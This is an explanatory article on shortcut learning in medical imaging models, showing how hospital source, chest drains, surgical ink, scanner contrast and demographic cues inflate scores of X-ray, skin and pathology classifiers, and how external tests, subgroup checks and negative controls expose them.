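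The same arithmetic accounts for the pooled model's score. Suppose someone sorted the images by hospital and used the model only to rank patients within each hospital, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733. The AUC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.93. The model scored 0.931, about the same as if it had sorted by hospital first.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

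The problem can also arise inside one hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images.

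Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* showed saliency maps for individual patients. In one case, the model gave a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than for about 97% of the images in that dataset. On the map, the most suspicious parts of the right lung counted against pneumonia, and the lower edges of the image counted most strongly for it. To detect enlarged hearts, the model used the heart, but it also used the word "PORTABLE" printed on the image. A few maps are weak evidence about a model in general, but they illustrate how a correct answer can come from the wrong part of the image.

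### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The hospitals differed in their patients, labels and machines, any of which could have affected the scores. To isolate the link between hospital and pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The table's column for sorting by hospital shows the result of the calculation above for each dataset.

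| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Sorting by hospital alone | Model, internal test | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the internal and Indiana scores were practically equal. As the difference between the hospitals' pneumonia rates grew, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This happened whichever hospital had the higher rate, so it cannot be due to something about Mount Sinai's patients. This is the study's best evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia and kept almost everything else the same.

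The rise in the internal scores is well established, but the fall at Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced dataset and 0.552 to 0.730 for the dataset with the lowest score. If the fall is real, it is consistent with gradient starvation, in which an easy cue weakens the training signal for a harder feature.

### Training on more hospitals

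In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding training data from more hospitals helps, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on images from both hospitals. They compared the models' worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital.

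Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the 108 settings, even though that hospital was one of the two used in the test. With the total number of images held constant, the figure was 51%.

If the hospital cue is causing the errors, a model that associates one hospital with illness should improve on that hospital's ill patients and the other hospital's healthy patients, and get worse on the other two groups. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell. They also found that networks trained only to detect disease often had representations that could be used to perfectly separate hospitals absent from the training data.

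Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that the network relies less on the hospital cue for enlarged hearts because they are easier to detect. Zech had made a similar observation from the saliency maps.

Removing images until both hospitals have the same disease rate, as in Zech and colleagues' balanced dataset, often helped, but in some settings it gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on one hospital or on both without balancing. Pooling is not always harmful, either. Zech and colleagues' pooled model had the best score of the three at Indiana (0.815), although the confidence intervals overlap. Its internal score overstated its performance, but the extra data may still have made it somewhat better.

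### COVID-19 models and the worst case

In Zech and colleagues' data, some NIH patients had pneumonia and most Mount Sinai patients did not, so the hospital did not perfectly predict the diagnosis. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected people from another, because they had few images of infected patients. A model can reach an AUC of 1 on such a dataset by recognising only the source.

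DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach to see what the resulting models learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the NIH images as negatives. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, before COVID-19. In their second dataset, the 96,270 negative images came from a single hospital, while the 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals and a different period. This dataset still seemed safer than the first, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

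DenseNet-121 did very well on internal tests of both datasets, but the model trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance on the second. This presumably means half of its advantage over guessing, since halving the AUC itself would leave the model no better than guessing. The model trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the other dataset, so drawing both classes from one region did not remove the problem.

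Scores can fall for other reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two of them. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease, whereas a Spanish patient with a positive laboratory test might have normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. They also tried two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression on features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. Neither did better on external data.

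That seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that smaller networks can rely less on a cue, but those networks were trained with extra weight on the exceptions. The COVID-19 models could not have been trained this way, because their data contained no exceptions. Group DRO and last-layer retraining would also have had no rare groups to use. As Janizek explained in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, the usual techniques fail when the association between disease and source is perfect.

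### Finding the cues in the COVID-19 models

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out what the models relied on. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted the markers that label left and right, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the X-ray, and the diaphragm. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

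The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They used a version called CycleGAN, in which one generator makes negative X-rays look positive and another does the reverse. Training also penalizes the generators when an image converted in one direction and then back differs from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The differences between an original and its converted version show what separates the two classes in the data.

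The generators added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. They also made both lungs cloudier when converting an image to positive and clearer when converting it to negative. Cloudiness in both lungs is a real sign of COVID-19, so a network can learn the intended feature from these data. The COVID-19 models reliably assigned the converted images to their new class, but this does not show whether they relied on the lungs, the markers or the borders, because the generators had changed all three together. A proper counterfactual image would differ in only one of them.

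Swapping the markers by hand came closer to that. In one pair of images, giving the negative image the positive image's marker multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. Any cut-and-paste edit could disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only 4 raised the odds for the negative image as much, so the marker itself affected the model's output.

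The position of the shoulders also affected the model's predictions. The shoulders tended to appear at the very top of positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, its predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold, and again only 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These models probably did little direct harm. According to the Allen School article, at least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. DeGrave judged that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

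### Cues that pass an external test

The markers differed between datasets, so an external test could expose a model that relied on them. Other cues carry over between hospitals. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model that treats portable images as more likely to show pneumonia would probably do so successfully at a new hospital too, as Zech pointed out in a blog post. The model would be of limited use, because the doctors ordering the X-ray already know how ill the patient is and want to know what is in the lungs. Zech and colleagues gave chest drains as another example.

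DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both internal and external images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, recognising men can improve a model's predictions in both. Patient position also differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets.

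They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and superficial cues that also work at other hospitals could explain some of the rest. The conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such cues. They did establish that a good external score can't by itself rule out a shortcut.

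### Contrast and sharpness

Developers can crop out or cover a marker, but some cues affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied two such cues, contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Keeping only the lungs in the image does not remove these cues. They are also hard to correct, because disease itself appears as a change in contrast.

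Zhang and colleagues looked for the cue in a dataset before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it:

1. They took 46,894 X-rays without any abnormal findings and divided them at random into two halves.
2. They changed the sharpness of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They trained another network in the same way for contrast. Since no image showed disease, these detectors could learn only the planted difference.
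3. They checked the detectors on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months. The detectors should not be able to separate these two groups, and their AUCs were indeed between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers added the planted difference to one group, the detectors separated the groups perfectly.
4. They applied the detectors to other COVID-19 datasets.

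On COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detector separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUC of 0.81, although neither had been trained on any information about COVID-19. On three datasets that medical teams had assembled, both detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

The researchers then trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, which was similar in size, and tested both on those three datasets.

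| Trained on | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score was much worse everywhere else, but internal testing alone would have favoured it over the other model. The comparison suggests that a network can learn signs of COVID-19 that work at other hospitals if ill and healthy patients come from the same places. It does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the first model's failure, because COVIDx may contain other cues, such as markers. An AUC of 0.78 may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network can recognise COVID-19 on an X-ray.

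### Newer research models

More recent work on public data also found a gap between internal and external tests. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four large collections and tested every trained network on all four. The external AUC was lower than the internal one in 81 of 84 cases. The table gives their results for DenseNet-161, averaged over six labels, including pneumonia and "no finding".

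| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network that identified the source of an image almost perfectly. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found that networks can tell which public collection a chest X-ray belongs to. But shortcuts probably do not explain the whole gap. Many of the external scores are close to chance, far below those of Zech and colleagues, and they vary erratically. AUCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.860 among networks trained on the Boston data and tested on the Spanish data. The researchers trained each network only once. They also had to match labels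 that the collections define differently, and two radiologists disagreed with many of the labels they checked.

Other models have done well at unfamiliar hospitals. *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight existing models on images from four Chinese hospitals that had supplied none of the models' training data. The best, MAVL, was trained on X-rays paired with text, including separate descriptions of aspects of each disease, such as location, shape and texture. Its mean AUC for pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and fractures was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary ResNet. Markers from the training hospitals could not have produced these scores, so the models had probably learned a good deal about the diseases, although superficial cues that also appear at the new hospitals could have contributed.

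The eight models, all trained only on adults, did much worse on children. MAVL's AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.81 in children, and the average over all eight models fell from 0.81 to 0.57. The drop doesn't necessarily involve a shortcut, since a child's chest looks different and the task may have become harder.

### Products in clinical use

Hospitals now use commercial chest X-ray models, and several large evaluations of them appeared in 2026. Most report how a product performed at new hospitals without giving an internal score for comparison, so they cannot establish whether the gap between internal and external performance persists for these products. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial in Brazil, does acknowledge a gap between internal and external results. In the external test, on 1,092 X-rays, the AUCs for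 individual findings ranged from 0.81 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) to 0.96 for pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

Performance also varies between hospitals. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested the product hChestXR on 940 patients at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria, using CT scans to confirm which findings each patient had. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four hospitals. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whom the product flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it doesn't flag.

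| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy areas in the lung | 43–86% | 73–92% |
| Fluid around the lung | 69–91% | 81–95% |
| Nodule or mass | 58–83% | 83–94% |
| Atelectasis | 56–68% | 81–100% |

Some of these figures are based on very few patients. One hospital had only 14 patients with cloudy areas, so the differences in sensitivity for that finding could be due to chance. The hospitals also differed in their machines and in how ill their patients were, and Basar and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. The variation is a good reason to test a product locally, but it does not show that the product relies on a particular shortcut.

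Two British studies covered many more patients but pooled their accuracy results across hospitals. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the product qXR on 93,326 X-rays at five hospital trusts. Moving flagged X-rays to the front of the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. qXR marked at least one abnormality in 503 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer (90%), though not necessarily the cancer itself.

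Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a product from Annalise.ai in the background at seven trusts in Greater Manchester. It flagged 95.9% of 1,282 lung cancers, with an estimated specificity of 79.1%. These figures are probably optimistic because the study included only cancers for which a radiologist had already reported an abnormality on the X-ray, and the researchers, one of whom worked for the manufacturer, used the same data to choose which findings should trigger a flag.

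Good results for one product are weak evidence of how another will perform. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven manufacturers' products on the same 5,235 X-rays, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. According to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, all the images came from patients referred by primary care services to one centre in Sheffield, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the range. Some of it may reflect where each manufacturer set the threshold for flagging an X-ray, since a lower threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

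## Medical models checked on subgroups and on labels the image should not reveal

An external test needs images from a second hospital, and it can miss cues that both hospitals share. Two other designs need only one dataset. A subgroup check compares a model's performance on patients with and without a suspected cue. A negative control trains a model to predict a label that the image should not reveal, such as what the patient eats. If that model does better than guessing, the images must contain something indirectly linked to the label.

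### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

Doctors insert a chest drain after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on drains can score well and still miss the untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem by examining the errors of a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through the collapsed lungs the model had missed and noticed that many of these patients had no drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

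*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern with CheXNet, the model that Zech had reproduced. CheXNet did badly on collapsed lungs of every size when the patient had no chest tube, and notably better when the patient had one.

A lower score in one subgroup does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because the subgroup may be harder to diagnose. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. Doctors may leave a small lung collapse undrained, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 could reflect how visible the collapse was. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the benchmarking study grouped the patients without tubes by the size of the collapse.

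Testing a model on subgroups also requires choosing the right ones. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual check divides patients by attributes the hospital recorded, such as age or sex, so it misses unrecorded differences in the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the model's representations of patients with collapsed lungs. In the high-error cluster, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method did not find meaningful subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

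### Which patients to compare

The result of a subgroup check also depends on which patients without the disease are included. Suppose a program detects drains and nothing else, and that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 5% of other patients. Its AUC would be:

| Patients with a collapsed lung | Other patients | AUC of the drain detector |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.875 |
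| With a drain | All | 0.975 |
| Without a drain | All | 0.475 |
| With a drain | With a drain | 0.50 |
| Without a drain | Without a drain | 0.50 |

This program would have about the same overall AUC as the real model. The real model did much better than the program on patients without drains (AUC 0.77), so it had probably learned some signs of a collapsed lung as well.

The last two rows show how a check can go wrong. If everybody in a subgroup has a drain, the drain can't help rank them, so the program scores 0.50 in both subgroups and the gap disappears. The low scores would still reveal the problem here, but a model that combined the drain with some real signs of disease could score respectably in both subgroups with no gap between them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and collapsed lung, which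 shows whether errors concentrate among patients with a collapsed lung but no drain and patients with a drain but no collapsed lung, the two groups where the drain is misleading.

### Models trained on X-rays and reports

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, as CLIP learns from photographs and captions. They can then look for a disease without further training by comparing an X-ray's representation with that of a phrase such as "Chest pneumothorax". *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on the NIH images. Five did better on collapsed lungs with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a ranking measure suited to rare diseases. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had detected collapsed lungs no better than chance in another dataset, so its performance had little room to fall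 when drains were absent.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely by fitting linear probes for collapsed lung to the layers of its image network. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This small gap is hard to interpret. They counted patients with and without drains separately, both among those with collapsed lung and among those without it. If they also calculated the AUC within each subgroup, even a model that relied heavily on drains might show only a small gap.

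The drain labels are doubtful too. For patients without a collapsed lung, the labels came from another network, which labelled 46% of the test images as showing a drain. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Wrong labels mix the two subgroups, which tends to hide a real difference between them.

Drains can also make a model look biased for or against a group of patients. Earlier studies had found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the share of patients with drains also differed between men and women in two large datasets. In one of them, CheXpert, the difference in performance was statistically significant before the researchers balanced men and women by drain (p < 0.001) but not afterward (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain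 shortcut caused much of the difference. A hospital that saw only the results by sex might have blamed anatomy or too few images of one sex.

### Commercial detectors

At least one commercial product has passed a check of whether it relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a detector from Annalise.ai on 2,557 X-ray studies labelled by three chest radiologists. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside. The researchers then looked only at patients without a drain, including 65 with a simple collapse and 39 with a tension pneumothorax. The product did no worse on these patients, when only a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 was treated as important.

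This is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise a collapsed lung without the drain. Seah and colleagues suggest that the training labels explain the result. The product learned to detect 124 findings, including drains, so drains and collapsed lungs were labelled separately in its training data. The largest drop in AUC came in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that was not among the 124 findings. That fits the explanation, but collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down.

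The test is limited because the manufacturer ran it, although Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, and because the test images came from the same population as the training images. It also included only patients without drains, so it could not show whether the product raises false alarms when a patient has a drain but the lung has re-expanded. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists chest drains among the common causes of false alarms in such products. This may be because the products use drains as a shortcut, or because the edge of a drain can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. Skin folds and ribs also cause false alarms, which is consistent with the second explanation.

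Overall accuracy figures for newer products do not show whether the products rely on chest drains. Carey's *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* reports that nine products had accuracies between 79.5% and 93.9% on the same 394 X-rays. A product near the top of that range could still get part of its score by detecting drains. Buyers would need separate results for X-rays showing pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without a drain, a drain without pneumothorax, and neither.

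Another possible remedy, besides labelling drains, is to mark the edge of the collapsed lung in the training images, so that the network learns where the disease is as well as whether it is present. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) proposed this in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*.

### Surgical ink beside moles

Patients with drains also differ from patients without them in other ways. Winkler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) by photographing the same moles with and without the violet ink that surgeons often use to mark a suspicious mole before removing it. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with a surgical marker and photographed them again. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked photographs, then gave all three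 sets to a network approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

| Photographs | Benign moles flagged as melanoma | Melanomas detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 15.9% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 54.2% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 2.8% | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. Since the moles were the same, this is strong evidence that the ink affected the network. The results for the cropped photographs are harder to interpret, because they produced fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink. Cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by also removing other distractions or making the mole larger in the picture.

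The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which makes the problem look much smaller than it was. The ink tended to raise the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so most melanomas still ranked above most benign moles. But the network flags a mole when its score passes a fixed threshold, and the ink pushed many benign moles over it. A subgroup check should therefore report false alarms and missed cases at the threshold doctors will use, as well as the AUC.

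Winkler and colleagues suggest, but did not establish, that ink was more common beside melanomas in the training images, which would make it a cue like the drain. Ink might also change the output of a network that had never seen it, although it is less obvious why that would raise the melanoma score so consistently.

In a later study that Physician's Weekly summarises, the group added scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on the image. Four of them significantly lowered the network's specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flags every benign mole as melanoma. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly, so a test on melanomas alone would not have revealed the problem.

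### Beans and beer from knee X-rays

All these checks start with a suspected cue, but a negative control, which tests for a label the image should not reveal, can show that a dataset contains cues before anyone knows what they are. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease in which patients also answered questions about their diet. The networks learned to "predict" whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

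A knee's anatomy does not show whether a person eats beans, so the networks must have used something else that was linked to diet. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers that identify the clinic. In the earlier *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, the same group (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) trained an 18-layer network to identify which clinical centre had taken a knee X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients and their outcomes also differed considerably between centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict facts about a patient.

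Suppose two centres have the same number of patients, and 30% of the patients at one and 60% at the other eat refried beans. A network that only identified the centre would have an AUC of 0.65 for predicting bean eating. The same arithmetic applies to sorting pneumonia patients by hospital, but the result is obviously absurd when the label is bean eating.

The centre is probably not the only indirect link between the image and the label. A knee X-ray can also contain information about a person's sex, age and weight, all of which may be linked to drinking beer. A network that used this information would be responding to the patient's body rather than to the equipment, but it would still not be detecting beer. So a label that seems impossible to read from an image may have several indirect links to it, and predicting the label accurately does not show which one the network used.

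Dartmouth Health reports that the researchers had only marginal success in eliminating these biases, because the networks picked up other patterns. Hill said that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that when the researchers stop it from learning one cue, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored". Gradient starvation would produce this behaviour.

A negative control tests the dataset more than it tests any particular diagnostic model. A network trained to detect arthritis in the same X-rays might rely on the bones, because arthritis visibly changes them and eating beans does not. The result matters most for claims that a network has found a surprising new pattern, such as signs of a disease that doctors cannot see in an image. If networks can predict whether a patient eats beans from the same images, predicting the disease with moderate accuracy is weak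 evidence that the image shows it.

### Medical centres on microscope slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by cutting tissue into thin slices, staining them and examining them under a microscope. Laboratories differ in their stains, the thickness of their slices and the scanners they use to digitise the slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard and colleagues (2021) studied how these differences affect deep learning models. They used data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides from many American hospitals and other centres.

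Howard and colleagues found that networks could easily identify which centre had supplied a slide, even after the usual colour corrections. Survival, mutations and cancer stage also differed between centres. When slides from one centre appeared in both the training and test data, networks could use the centre to predict these outcomes, which inflated their scores. Howard and colleagues proposed putting all of a centre's slides in either the training set or the test set. This gives some of the benefits of an external test without collecting new data.

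Large pretrained pathology models still pick up signatures of the medical centre an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten of these models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For each image, they found the images with the most similar representations and checked whether these shared its tissue type or its medical centre. All ten models strongly encoded the centre, and only one encoded the biology more strongly, by a small margin. When a classifier built on these representations got the type of cancer wrong, it tended to confuse the image with images of other cancers from the same centre.

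Tumour markers can cause a similar problem inside a single centre. A marker is a property, such as a mutation, that laboratories normally detect with a separate test and researchers hope to predict from the slide alone. Markers often occur together. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF are more common in tumours that cannot repair certain errors in their DNA. A network could therefore appear to detect the mutation when it has only learned what tumours with the repair defect look like. Dawood and colleagues (2024), in *Buyer Beware*, found that predictions of one marker do depend on other markers. Testing the network only on tumours with the repair defect can expose the problem, because a network that detects the mutation itself should still work in that subgroup.

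### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists normally cannot do this. The networks also worked on data from other hospitals, so a marker or scanner specific to one hospital cannot explain the result.

The researchers looked for other explanations, but body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55 and the patients' diseases with 0.61, both far too low to account for the networks' performance. The networks could even recognise race in images that Sourget and colleagues describe as "heavily corrupted". Nobody has identified the cue, so race is harder to deal with than a drain, which developers can label or cover.

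Models also encode race without being trained to recognise it. Sourget and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict patients' characteristics from the representations of their six chest X-ray models. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the six models.

| Characteristic | Classifier using the most similar images | Small network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.56–0.89 | 0.86–0.97 |
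| Age | 0.54–0.77 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Race | 0.53–0.62 | 0.67–0.80 |

Whether race seems to be encoded therefore depends partly on the classifier. The first one predicted race only slightly better than chance, while the small network did considerably better with the same representations. When the researchers plotted the representations in two dimensions, they saw no separation by race, sex or age, so the lack of visible separation in a plot doesn't show that race isn't encoded.

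### Encoding an attribute and using it

None of this shows that a model uses race to detect disease. A network that has learned the shape of the chest to find an enlarged heart may encode the patient's sex as a by-product. Sourget and colleagues make the same point about their own results. Their models encoded race, but the gaps in performance between racial groups were mostly small. The gaps between age groups were larger, but older patients may also be harder to diagnose.

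Age is a difficult case because many diseases are more common in older people, and some signs of ageing are also signs of disease. A model that responds to signs of ageing may be doing what a good doctor does. Removing all information about age could make the model worse at its task, so a developer needs to know whether its use of age causes more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

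Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, which share all the earlier layers. Training the age output can push the shared layers to encode age more strongly, and reversing the direction of that push makes them encode it less. The researchers trained many versions with different settings, then measured how well each one encoded age and how much its error rates differed between age groups.

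If the model uses age as a shortcut, the differences in error rates should grow as the encoding gets stronger. If they stay the same, something else must be the cause, such as poorer images of some patients. Brown and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions and found cases in which a model was unfair but shortcut learning was not responsible. The test provides much better evidence than a probe because it shows the effect of changing the encoding. However, changing the encoding may also alter other things in the shared layers, including features that the model needs to recognise the disease.

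Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined what happens when such models are used at new hospitals. They trained models on chest X-rays and also studied images of skin and eyes. Models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Methods that discourage the shortcut reduced these differences with little loss of overall performance on data like the training data. But a model that was fair at its original hospital often was not fair elsewhere. The models that were fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded the least demographic information.

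That supports the view that demographic shortcuts do harm, although Yang and colleagues compared models that differed in several ways. It also gives developers a reason to measure how much demographic information a model encodes, even though encoding it does not prove that the model uses it. When two models are equally accurate, developers can choose the one that encodes less.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

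Editing the image tests more directly whether a model uses a cue. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. They wanted to know whether models treat one disease as a cue for another. Very ill patients often have several conditions, so a model could learn to raise its score for every disease whenever a patient looks ill. A model relying on this cue would still pass many external tests, because diseases occur together at other hospitals too.

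Two radiologists checked 800 edited images. About 93% looked realistic, and for the six diseases the researchers kept, the chosen disease appeared in 89% to 99% of cases. The researchers then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and measured how far each model's scores moved within their usual range.

All the models tested raised their scores for diseases that nobody had added. The effect was strongest in ElixrB, a large pretrained model, whose scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles.

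Some of these rises were justified. The generator often enlarged the heart unprompted, in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other diseases and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was correct. But the enlarged hearts cannot easily explain why adding fluid to the lungs also changed the scores for a hernia.

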